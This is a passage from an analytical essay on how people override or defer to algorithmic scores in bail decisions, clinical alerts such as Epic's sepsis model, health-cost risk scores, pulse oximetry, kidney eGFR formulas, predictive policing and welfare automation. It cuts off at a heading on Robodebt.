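People may also reject a formula simply because they have seen it make mistakes. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which participants watched an algorithm make forecasts, a human make them, both, or neither. They then chose whether their pay would depend on the algorithm's future forecasts or the human's. One task was to use business students' applications to predict how well the students would do.

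The algorithm's forecasts were more accurate than the human's, but participants who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it than those who had not. This was true even of people who had just seen it outperform the human. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that people lose more confidence in an algorithm than in a person who makes the same mistake. If this is also true in hospitals, alerts are at a disadvantage, because a nurse sees every false alert but may never learn about an illness that she and her colleagues missed.

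This result may not carry over fully to a doctor overriding one warning about one patient, because the participants were choosing a forecaster for small sums in an unfamiliar task. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that lay people gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm. Most of those participants had not seen the algorithm err, which may explain why the two results differ. National security professionals who forecast for a living gave the advice less weight than lay people did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result.

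Aversion also seems to depend on control. In a follow-up study, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly.

### Bail judges against an algorithm

Judges in the United States decide soon after an arrest whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, tested whether an algorithm would have chosen better. They used New York City arrests from 2008 to 2013 to train a model that predicts whether a defendant will fail to appear in court, based on age, charge and criminal record. The judges never saw the predictions, so the results are about decisions made without an algorithm's help.

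The records show only what released defendants did, so if the model would free someone whom the judge jailed, nobody knows whether that person would have come back to court. Kleinberg and colleagues partly solved this problem by comparing lenient judges with strict ones, who saw similar defendants because cases went to whoever was on duty. They took the people whom lenient judges had released and used the model to choose the riskiest of them for jail, until its release rate matched that of the stricter judges. The outcomes were known for everyone in this comparison, and the model's extra detentions prevented more missed court dates than the strict judges' did.

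The most commonly quoted figures come from a broader simulation. With the same number of people in jail, the model would have cut failures to appear by up to 24.7%, or it could have cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no more failures. The researchers had to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved much like released ones with similar records. That assumption fails if judges jailed people for good reasons that the records leave out. The comparison of lenient and strict judges is therefore stronger evidence, though it only shows what happens when the model jails more people.

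Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to imitate the judges instead of predicting what defendants would do. From this they concluded, in the 2017 working paper, that judges respond to "noise" as if it were signal, much as Meehl feared.

### What happened when judges overrode the score

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest, and a recommendation to release or detain. A new-arrest score of 6 always produced a recommendation to detain.

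The judges overrode the algorithm's recommendation in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the people it would have released and released 54% of those it would have detained. The recommendation still influenced them, since release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the advice changed from release to detain.

A judge may override the algorithm because she wants to release more people in general or because she thinks it has misjudged this defendant. Angelova and colleagues isolated the second reason by holding each judge's release rate fixed. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they compared the share of released defendants who missed court or were rearrested with the share expected if the 80% with the lowest scores had been released instead.

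They too had to estimate what detained people would have done if released. Cases reached judges more or less at random within a shift, and some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, so those judges' results show how people below that score behave as a group. Where no judge released everyone, the researchers extended the trend across judges to a release rate of 100%. Without this extrapolation, the data are compatible with anything from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

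With it, the estimate is 90%. Misconduct among the defendants whom judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher than under the algorithm at the same release rates, an increase of about 15%. About 69% of judges did worse than they would have by picking people at random, though the standard error is 14 points, so the true share could be as low as about four in ten. The researchers also estimate that releasing everybody would have led to misconduct in 14.7% of cases, compared with 15.9% among the people whom the judges chose to release. This gap suggests that the judges were not good at finding the dangerous defendants, but it is only slightly larger than the standard error of the 14.7% estimate, so it does not establish that they jailed the safer ones.

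The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, and they overrode it about as often as their colleagues, so the override rate does not separate good judges from bad ones. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and financial resources, which the algorithm did not take into account, while the others put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The better judges seem to have recognised when facts missing from the algorithm justified an override. The weaker judges detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

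Other aims probably don't explain the judges' result. The law in this city allowed them to consider only the risk of misconduct, and the result hardly changed when the researchers weighted each offence by its cost to society (91% of judges did worse). But the judges usually decided from the written report, before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, so they had little chance to learn anything the report left out. A judge who spends an hour on a case might add more.

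This is the strongest field evidence that overrides often make decisions worse, and the journal version keeps the 90% and 10% figures. But pushing judges to follow advice more often won't necessarily help. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain just before the vote, and misconduct rates barely changed. Judges who override software may also still be influenced by it. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, reports that adding a recommendation changed judges' bail decisions even when the predictions stayed the same.

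### Drug warnings that doctors dismiss

When a doctor prescribes on a computer, the software may warn that the drug interacts with another, that the patient has an allergy, or that the dose is too high for weak kidneys. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed the early studies and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of these alerts.

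Those numbers sound alarming, but an override is not always a mistake. The patient may have taken both drugs together for years, or the doctor may already have planned a blood test to watch for the interaction. Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, examined 157,483 alerts in US outpatient practices. Doctors overrode about 53% of them, and reviewers who checked a sample judged about 53% of the overrides appropriate. The average hides a large difference between types of warning:

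| Type of alert | Share that doctors overrode | Share of those overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Drug or dose unsuitable for weak kidneys | 78% | 12% |

Doctors dismissed allergy and kidney alerts equally often, but they were nearly always right to dismiss the allergy alerts and nearly always wrong to dismiss the kidney alerts. A hospital that tracked only override rates would miss this difference.

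Dismissing most alerts can be rational. Checking an alert is worthwhile when the chance that it is right, multiplied by the benefit of catching a real problem, is greater than the value of the time spent checking. If one alert in 100 is right and each takes two minutes to check, doctors spend 200 minutes for every real problem they find. That time is well spent if the problem could kill the patient, but not if it is a mild rash. The calculation therefore has to be made separately for each type of alert. Alert fatigue does harm when the habit of dismissing alerts, which is sensible for most of the alerts that created it, spreads to those worth checking. For example, a doctor who has clicked through dozens of pointless allergy warnings may dismiss a kidney warning because it looks the same.

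### The cry-wolf effect and the meaning of silence

False alarms make people less likely to respond to later alarms, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. In laboratory work from the 1990s, James Bliss and colleagues found that most people responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. If a quarter of the alarms were true, they responded to roughly a quarter.

Answering only a random share of alarms is usually a bad policy. When most alarms are false, a person who answers a random quarter of them will miss three quarters of the real emergencies and still spend most of their responses on false alarms. Unless they can tell which alarms are more likely to be real, they should answer all of them if the average alarm is worth answering, and none if it isn't.

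Frequent false alarms do not inevitably lead people to ignore genuine ones. Wickens and colleagues (2009) examined nearly 500 alerts warning air traffic controllers that two aircraft might come too close. Almost half were false, but controllers at centres with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore genuine ones. They could see the aircraft on radar and had often acted before the alert sounded. A nurse cannot see sepsis developing in the same way.

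The engineer Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance, which is responding when a warning system sounds, from reliance, which is assuming that all is well when it stays silent. In the simplest account, false alarms reduce compliance and missed events reduce reliance. A nurse could therefore dismiss most sepsis alerts, the mistake this view warns about, and still feel reassured about patients who never trigger one, the mistake the human-factors view warns about.

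The distinction between compliance and reliance matters when choosing a threshold, because a lower threshold gives staff less reason to respond to each alert but more reason to trust that no alert means no problem. The two are not fully independent, though. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) found that frequent false alarms weakened reliance as well as compliance, perhaps because people who see a system make one kind of error come to doubt it altogether.

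### The Epic sepsis alert

The argument that staff should heed alerts assumes that the alerts are good. The best-known test of that assumption evaluated the original version of Epic's sepsis score, which hundreds of US hospitals had installed. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked the score against the records of 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, or 7%.

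At a threshold of 6, the score triggered alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). About 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess eight patients to find one case, even if they looked only at each patient's first alert. The AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

Many of the correct alerts gave doctors no new information. Of the sepsis patients the score caught, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics. The score flagged 6,971 hospital stays in all, or about 38 for every patient whose treatment an alert might have brought forward. A doctor who mostly ignored this alert was probably making a reasonable choice.

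Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports Epic's reply that the threshold was low and would therefore produce many false positives. Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients in which use of the system was associated with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. But the model missed 67% of cases at the threshold used and would have missed more at a higher one, and the AUC does not depend on the threshold. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that the threshold used, 6, was within the range Epic recommended.

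The number of alerts can also change while the software stays the same. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) followed up nurses' complaints of too many alerts early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The hospitals had 35% fewer patients, but daily alerts had risen by 43% because the remaining patients were sicker and many had symptoms like those of sepsis.

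Epic released a second version in 2022. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still had the original. In a 2026 study of four health systems, Wong and colleagues ran the old version silently beside the new one, and the new one did better at every site and threshold.

| Evaluation | Version | Sepsis cases caught | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
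|---|---|---|---|
| Wong, Otles and colleagues, Michigan | Original | 33% | 12% |
| Wong and colleagues, four health systems | Original | 60% | 7–14% |
| Wong and colleagues, four health systems | Second, tuned locally | 60% | 13–26% |
| Tuttle and colleagues, Boston area | Second, not tuned | 62% | 14.5% |

The second version also seems to give doctors information they lack. Its correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the site, before a clinician first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test. Ignoring such an alert could delay a patient's treatment by hours. But Epic's prediction models more broadly performed only modestly in a review of 22 external studies published up to August 2025, covering 2.3 million patients, according to the trade publication TechTarget.

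Even the better model creates a lot of work for staff. Wong and colleagues calculated that hospitals would handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. They recommend silencing further alerts for a patient for some hours after one fires, which reduces the total but doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely above chance. Patients who developed sepsis had often set off a false alert early on, which silenced the later, correct one. The real harm would probably be smaller than in the simulation, because a nurse who responded to the early alert might have watched the patient more closely.

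An alert can also be absent simply because the second version gives no usable score in a patient's first hour until a blood count is back. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the definition of sepsis before that point, so the absence of an alert was not evidence that they were free of sepsis.

None of this shows whether patients do better when staff respond. Adams and colleagues (2022) offer some evidence from a different sepsis system, TREWS, at five US hospitals. They studied 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before treatment began. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, deaths in hospital were 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did. Doctors may have confirmed the clearest cases fastest, and those patients may have differed in ways that the adjustment missed. Still, if prompt confirmation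 caused even half of the difference, dismissing the alert led to some avoidable deaths.

### Accurate predictions of the wrong thing

A critic can accept the evidence for formulas and still object that a score may accurately predict the wrong target. The original Epic sepsis model is a clear example. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The model was in effect predicting when doctors would recognise sepsis. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 using its own definition. The Michigan team used a clinical definition, excluded scores from after clinicians had intervened, and got 0.63.

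Doctors who dismissed the alert were therefore ignoring a score that was fairly good by Epic's definition but poor by the definition that matters to patients. The same doubt applies to the bail studies, because an arrest is not the same as a crime.

Defenders of formulas can answer that human judgement also has targets, and that these are harder to inspect. Nobody can look up what a judge means when she calls a defendant dangerous, but Singh could read Epic's definition of sepsis and say what was wrong with it, and Epic then changed it. This is a fair reply, but the new definition fixes only part of the problem because it still depends on clinicians' orders for cultures and antibiotics. If nobody recognises or treats a patient's sepsis, the patient is recorded as not having it, and a low score from the model is counted as correct.

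## The view that the data are skewed before anyone sees the score

Researchers who blame the data see the Epic sepsis model's flawed target as one example of a common problem. They think the dispute over whether staff follow scores too often or too seldom starts too late, because something in the case is already wrong for one group of people before anyone opens it.

A reviewer checks a score by comparing it with other evidence. This catches a model's mistake if the patient's chart contradicts it. If the chart itself is wrong, the score and the chart agree, and a careful reviewer will approve the result. By Jovchevski and colleagues' definition, that reviewer isn't biased, because no contrary evidence was available.

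The strength of this argument depends on how the error arose. A model may predict the wrong thing, an instrument or formula may measure the right thing inaccurately, or past decisions may have determined what people recorded. In some of the best-documented cases, the file contained contrary evidence that reviewers could have used.

### A health score that predicted cost

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial risk scores to choose who gets them. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used score, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015.

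The hospital's system automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for enrolment. It referred patients to their primary care doctor only if they were above the 55th percentile. The doctor received information from the patient's health records and insurance claims and considered whether the patient would benefit from enrolling.

The programme was meant for people with great health needs, but the model predicted total medical spending in the following year. Black and White patients with similar scores went on to have almost equal spending. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, the average was $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients were considerably sicker at the same score. At the 97th percentile they had 4.8 active chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients, and they also had worse blood pressure, diabetes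 and anaemia.

The two findings are consistent because the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, time off work, distrust of doctors and the way doctors treat Black patients. The model did not use race as an input, but an accurate forecast of spending still reflected the gap. An audit that compared the score only with actual spending would have found little wrong with it.

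To estimate the effect on who got help, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above a threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients being swapped were equally ill. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of those identified from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% figure depends on measuring need by the number of chronic illnesses, which counts mild and severe conditions equally, so it is better evidence that the gap is large than of its exact size.

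The doctors could have corrected some of this. Only 1.3% of the yearly patient records ended in enrolment, so a lot depended on which of the many referred patients they chose. Of those who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The share would have been 18.3% if the programme had picked people at random from among those with similar scores, and the difference is not statistically significant. It would have been 26.9% if the programme had picked the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level, and 29.2% if it had ignored the cost score and enrolled the sickest.

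These simulations count against the strongest version of the data view. Reviewers could have achieved most of the improvement without changing the score, because the patients' records showed their illnesses. In practice, they achieved about a tenth of what was possible at the scores they were given. That comparison is a little unfair to the doctors, because the simulated reviewer had a trained model and could rank thousands of patients, while a family doctor considers one referral at a time and has no way of noticing that Black patients with a given score tend to be sicker. Eligibility rules also affected who enrolled. The study doesn't show whether the doctors trusted the score, lacked time or had other reasons for their choices.

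Changing the target had a much larger effect. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way on the same kind of data, but gave each a different target. They then looked at the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Target | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic illnesses in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
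| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The model trained on illness nearly doubled the Black share of the top group and was only somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Predicting cost could be defended because saving money was one of the programme's aims, and the researchers accept that it was a reasonable choice. But these programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies, so even a health system concerned only with its budget would have had good reason to predict avoidable cost instead. That target alone would have raised the Black share by half.

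The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering almost 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Because this was a recalculation on past records, it shows that the score can be made much fairer, but not how many more Black patients got a nurse as a result.

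Finding such an error may not take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that identified the less distorted target in this scenario using data from 1,024 patients, 3% of those available. But the method can only choose a better target if one has been recorded. The hospital had recorded illnesses as well as costs, whereas a police department has no comparable record of undiscovered crimes.

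### An oxygen reading that is too high

A pulse oximeter is a clip that shines light through a finger to estimate how much oxygen the blood is carrying. Pigment in the skin absorbs some of the light, and many devices don't fully allow for this. The error can also affect the many scores and rules that use oxygen levels.

Sjoding and colleagues drew wide attention to the problem in 2020 with a short report in the New England Journal of Medicine. They compared oximeter readings with arterial blood tests, which are much more reliable. At the University of Michigan, they looked at patients whose oximeter showed 92% to 96%, a range that usually causes little alarm. The blood test showed less than 88% in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from White patients.

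For *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) measured each patient's skin colour with an instrument because race is a rough substitute for it. They tested five fingertip devices that England's National Health Service had given people to use at home during the COVID-19 pandemic. The study covered more than 900 intensive-care patients and over 11,000 measurements, according to HealthDay's *Fingertip Blood Oxygen Monitors Are Less Accurate For People Of Color* (2026). All five devices gave higher readings on darker skin, by up to 1.5 percentage points on average, and missed more cases of low oxygen in patients with darker skin.

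An error of 1.5 points is harmless for most patients, but it matters near a threshold. Under the study's two thresholds, a person at home should seek medical help at a reading of 94% or lower and go to an emergency department at 92% or lower. Suppose two people both have a true level of 91%, and their device is accurate on light skin but reads 1.5 points too high on dark skin. The lighter-skinned person sees 91% and goes to hospital, while the darker-skinned person sees about 92.5% and is advised only to seek medical help.

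The same error can affect a score that works as designed. The National Early Warning Score gives 3 points for an oxygen reading of 91% or less and 2 points for 92% or 93%. If a patient's other signs add up to 4 points, a correct reading of 91% brings the total to 7 and prompts a call to the response team. An incorrect reading of 93% leaves the total one point short, and a nurse who checked the addition would find no mistake.

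*Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports a similar effect in sleep studies, which often use oxygen readings to grade the severity of sleep apnoea. Oxygen-based scoring picked up about 20% fewer of the breathing events that airflow sensors detected in Black participants than in White ones. The severity score is a count of these events, so missing some can make a patient's illness seem milder than it is.

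*Differential pulse oximetry readings between ethnic groups and delayed transfer* looked for harm in practice among 748 adults with COVID-19 whom a large teaching hospital had moved to intensive care. Their oximeter readings at the time of transfer were similar across ethnic groups, but the median oxygen level measured by blood test was 94.4% in White patients, 93.0% in Black or mixed-ethnicity patients and 91.6% in Indian or Pakistani patients. One would expect this pattern if doctors waited for the same reading in everyone and the reading was too high for some. It doesn't prove that they did, since the groups may also have differed in how late they came to hospital or in their other illnesses.

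Here too, a reviewer could have noticed a warning sign. White patients in that study averaged 26 breaths a minute, compared with 31 for Black or mixed-ethnicity patients. Anyone at the bedside could have counted the breaths and suspected that the oxygen reading was too high. A blood sample from an artery would have shown the true level, but doctors have less reason to order one when the oximeter reading is reassuring. Martin's team suggests reading the oximeter alongside other signs and symptoms in patients with darker skin. This is sensible advice, but it depends on busy staff remembering it.

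*Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation*, a systematic review, reports that 9 of 18 prospective clinical studies found no inaccuracy related to skin tone. Some of these studies had little chance of finding any. The largest had 400 participants, only one of whom had dark skin. Devices also differ, so a result for one brand may not apply to another.

Regulators have moved slowly. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first warned about the problem in 2021, according to MedTech Dive. In January 2025 it issued *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, a draft that would replace guidance from 2013. The draft recommends that manufacturers test devices across the range of skin pigmentation and state prominently when a device performs comparably across that range. It is not binding, and Healthcare IT News' *FDA updates guidance on pulse ox devices used in healthcare* notes that it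 leaves out the wellness and sports devices that the agency does not review. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that in October 2026 the final version was still on the agency's second-tier list for the coming year.

In July, Philips (2026) announced FDA clearance for a sensor whose accuracy, by the company's own figures, differed by less than 0.5% between light-skinned and dark-skinned test groups. If independent tests confirm this, the error is largely an engineering problem that better hardware can solve, though hospitals and households would still have to replace the devices they already own.

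### A kidney formula with a term for race

Oximeters give inaccurate readings because they don't adjust enough for skin colour. In kidney medicine, scientists added an adjustment for race, which delayed treatment for some of the patients it applied to.

Doctors usually estimate kidney function from a patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product. A lower estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR) means worse kidney function. A formula that laboratories widely used from 2009 multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients. SRTR (2024), the US registry of transplant data, explains that such an adjustment made a Black patient's kidneys appear healthier than those of a non-Black patient with the same creatinine, age and sex.

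In the United States, a patient who is not yet on dialysis can start to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant when their estimated kidney function falls to 20 or below. If the estimate without the race term is 18, a White patient can start building up time, but a Black patient can't, because the formula multiplies the Black patient's estimate by 1.159, which raises it to 20.9.

The term had this effect on every Black patient whose unadjusted estimate was between about 17.3 and 20. Someone who loses 2 points of kidney function a year takes about 16 months to pass through that range. Time on the list counts towards a patient's priority for an organ, so the delay could still lower their priority years later.

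A kidney specialist could see this by dividing 20.9 by 1.159, since the creatinine result was in the file and the multiplier was public. But the listing rule used the official estimate, so a doctor who disagreed with the formula couldn't start the patient's waiting time on that basis alone.

The term had a scientific rationale. In the studies behind the formula, Black participants had better measured kidney function on average than others with the same creatinine. Inker and colleagues, who published a replacement in 2021, found that the old formula overestimated Black participants' kidney function by a median of 3.7 points. Their new formula, which leaves out race, underestimates it by 3.6. The typical error for Black patients as a group is therefore about as large as before, but it now tends to put them on the list early instead of late. Because the two formulas have similar average accuracy,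 the case for the new one depends partly on the consequences of each error.

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the US transplant list, banned formulas with a race term on 27 July 2022. In January 2023 it began correcting past waiting times. Transplant programmes had to check every candidate for eligibility. Under the rule in OPTN (2025), a Black candidate qualifies if documents show an estimate that was above 20 with the race term and would have been 20 or less without it. OPTN backdates the candidate's waiting time to the date of that estimate.

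The latest count comes from a study of 181,314 transplant candidates by Khazanchi and colleagues, published in JAMA Internal Medicine in March 2026 (HealthDay, 2026). More than 21,000 candidates received extra waiting time between January 2023 and June 2025, with a median gain of 1.7 years, according to Epocrates' *Race-neutral kidney function policy boosts transplant access for Black patients* (2026). Among Black candidates, the policy was associated with 5.3 additional transplants per 1,000 listings.

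This correction is unusually thorough because OPTN changed the formula and also applied the change to people the old one had already affected. But the policy wasn't randomly assigned, so other changes in transplantation may explain part of the increase. Epocrates calls the rise short-term, and ConsultantLive reports that transplant rates are declining. The policy also covers only people on the waiting list who can produce an old laboratory result. It doesn't help patients who died before the correction or whose doctors never referred them because their kidneys looked healthy enough.

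### Patrols that produce their own evidence

A wrong target or a faulty sensor distorts each case separately, whereas a feedback loop passes the distortion on to later cases. Police records are the standard example, because officers mostly discover crime where they are sent.

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested this with drug crime in Oakland, California. They gave the city's police records of drug crime to the published algorithm of PredPol, a program that several US police forces had bought to decide where to patrol. Each recorded incident raises the algorithm's predicted crime rate in that place for a while, somewhat as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks. Lum and Isaac separately estimated where people actually used drugs by combining a national health survey with a simulated population of the city.

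One map showed estimated drug use spread across the city, while the other showed police records concentrated in a few areas. Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* reports a 200-fold difference in recorded drug arrests between those areas and others. The algorithm's predictions followed the records. According to the American Mathematical Society (AMS), the algorithm would have targeted Black residents about twice as often as White ones, although estimated drug use rates were similar in both groups. The skewed records alone produced this result. Lum and Isaac then assumed that extra patrols would find extra crime and added those finds to the records, and the algorithm predicted more and more crime in the same places.

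One objection is that the survey shows where drug users live, whereas police records show where officers find them. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group, where Lum worked, replies in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. It adds that the loop doesn't depend on the estimates, since even perfectly representative records would become unrepresentative once police used them to direct patrols. This answers the objection for the loop, but the twofold racial gap is less certain because it does depend on the estimates.

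Ensign, Friedler and colleagues explained the loop with a simple mathematical model in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017). In the model, an urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, red for district A and black for district B. Each morning someone draws a ball at random and puts it back, and the day's only patrol goes to the district of that colour. The chance of a patrol in A is A's share of all the records. If the patrol finds a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour.

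Suppose the two districts have the same amount of crime, and an officer in either one has a 40% chance of finding some on a given day. For historical reasons, A starts with 60 records and B with 20. Over the next 100 days, the officer spends about 75 in A and finds 30 crimes, and spends 25 in B and finds 10. On average, the records develop like this:

| | Records in A | Records in B | Share of patrols in A |
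|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 20 | 75% |
| After 100 days | 90 | 30 | 75% |
| After 1,000 days | 360 | 120 | 75% |

The department never learns that the districts are equal, even though it collects more data every day. The starting records alone determine how likely each long-run share is. In a single run, chance could move the share somewhat, typically to between 65% and 84%, but it would almost never reach the correct 50%.

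A supervisor who checked the predictions against recorded crime would find them accurate. The model predicts that three quarters of recorded crime will come from A, and three quarters of it does. The officers' reports are honest and each arrest may be justified. The feedback loop is therefore the strongest example for the claim that a reviewer can't correct a decision based on skewed data. With the health score, the contrary evidence was in the patient's file. Here it would be crimes in B on days when no officer was there, which nobody recorded. Benefit-fraud systems can have the same gap if they learn only from the people investigators chose to examine.

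If crime rates are equal, then, the original imbalance persists but does not grow on average. It does grow if the department always sends its patrol to the district with more records, because A then gets every visit and B never adds another record. An imbalance also grows if crime rates differ even slightly. Ensign and colleagues prove that if a visit to A finds crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11% of the time, the urn eventually sends every patrol to B, even though B's share of the crime justifies only slightly more than half of them.

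The runaway can take a very long time, though. In this version of the urn, A's records grow roughly as B's records raised to the power 10/11. If both districts start with 100 records, B will still have only about 70% of the total when the total reaches a million. The runaway is much faster if crime rates differ more, or if the model discards old records, as PredPol does. In one comparison from a simulation with Oakland's figures, where 1% of the balls disappeared each day, the busiest area was getting practically all of the patrols within 1,000 days, when it should have received 57%.

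Calls from residents weaken the loop because they reach the police regardless of where officers patrol. When Ensign and colleagues gave these reports and officers' own discoveries equal weight, the error shrank but did not disappear. They also propose a repair that leaves the prediction software unchanged. The department keeps each discovery with a probability equal to the other district's share of patrols. In the example, it would keep on average a quarter of the 30 crimes found in A and three quarters of the 10 found in B, or 7.5 from each. The new records would then correctly show the districts as equal, and over time they would outweigh the old ones. The repair assumes that officers and residents notice crime equally well in both districts. Ensign and colleagues say that there is considerable evidence against this assumption, and that the repair might fail without it.

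Real patrols may also differ from the model. An officer's presence may prevent crime, in which case heavy patrols would lower the number of crimes recorded in A and the loop would partly correct itself. Officers may also record more or fewer minor offences in a place they visit daily. The Oakland simulation used drug offences, which police mostly find by looking for them, but police departments often use such software for burglary and car theft, which victims usually report.

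The best field evidence comes from Los Angeles, where researchers, including some of PredPol's founders, ran a randomised trial. On some days officers received the software's map, and on others a map drawn by the department's crime analysts. The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between the two. This is evidence against the prediction that the software makes unequal policing worse. But the analysts worked from the same police records, so both maps could have been skewed to the same degree. Comparing days within one trial is also a poor way to detect a feedback loop that may take years to develop.

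A department could test for the loop by sending a small share of its patrols to places chosen at random. In the example of two equal districts, random patrols over 100 days would visit each district about 50 times and find about 20 crimes in each, which would contradict the 60 and 20 in the old records.

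## The view that the fault lies in how institutions use thresholds

Writers who blame institutions think the most important choice is how an organisation uses its predictions. They think the harm comes mainly from the actions it allows on the basis of a flag, such as creating a debt, stopping a payment or making someone prove their innocence. A police department, for example, could use a map of likely crime to route a patrol car or to justify searching everyone on a street. It would still have to decide how to use the map after confirming that its records were skewed.

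We can see why by applying the earlier example of 10,000 people to a benefits office. Suppose the office overpaid 200 people, and its computer flags 160 of them along with 980 people who were paid correctly. If a clerk phones the employer after every flag, most of the 980 will never hear about it. Suppose the office instead sends every flagged person a letter asking for proof of income, and charges a debt to anyone who doesn't reply. In pilots of the Australian scheme described below, only about 40% of people made contact. At that rate, 588 of the 980 correctly paid people would be charged a debt, although the computer's error rates are the same in both cases.

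The right threshold also differs between the two offices. The office that phones employers can set a low one, because a false flag takes up a few minutes of its time. The office that issues debts should set a much higher one, but it has little reason to, because a false flag harms the recipient rather than the office. O'Sullivan (2026), in *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality*, makes this point about the Dutch system, in which the state gained when an accusation was right and the accused family bore all the harm when it was wrong. He adds that equal error rates across groups would not make a system acceptable if its purpose is punitive.

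### Notice and a chance to answer

In US law, due process means that the government must tell people what it plans to take from them and why, and give them a chance to answer. The legal scholar Danielle Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that automated systems undermine both requirements. Programmers who translate a law into code can alter it without anyone noticing. She reported that programmers in Colorado built more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system, which then decided hundreds of thousands of cases wrongly. People often couldn't find out which rule the computer had applied to them, so they had nothing specific to dispute at a hearing.

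Citron also expected automation bias to weaken the hearings, because officials may presume that the computer is right. She proposed that systems record the rules behind each decision, and that hearing officers explain in detail any reliance on the computer's answer. She thus accepts much of the human-factors account, but even an attentive official can do little without a record of how the computer reached its decision.

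An administrative rule can do harm without a risk score. *Automating Inequality* (2018), by the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, describes how Indiana moved its welfare applications in 2006 to a privately run system of call centres and scanned documents. A missing document or a missed call could count as a failure to cooperate, which ended the claim. The state denied about a million applications in three years, 54% more than in the three years before.

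Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, warned in 2019 that governments were using digital systems to cut welfare budgets and police the people who depend on welfare. CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal* notes that the inquiry into Australia's Robodebt scheme later quoted him.

### Robodebt and the averaged income

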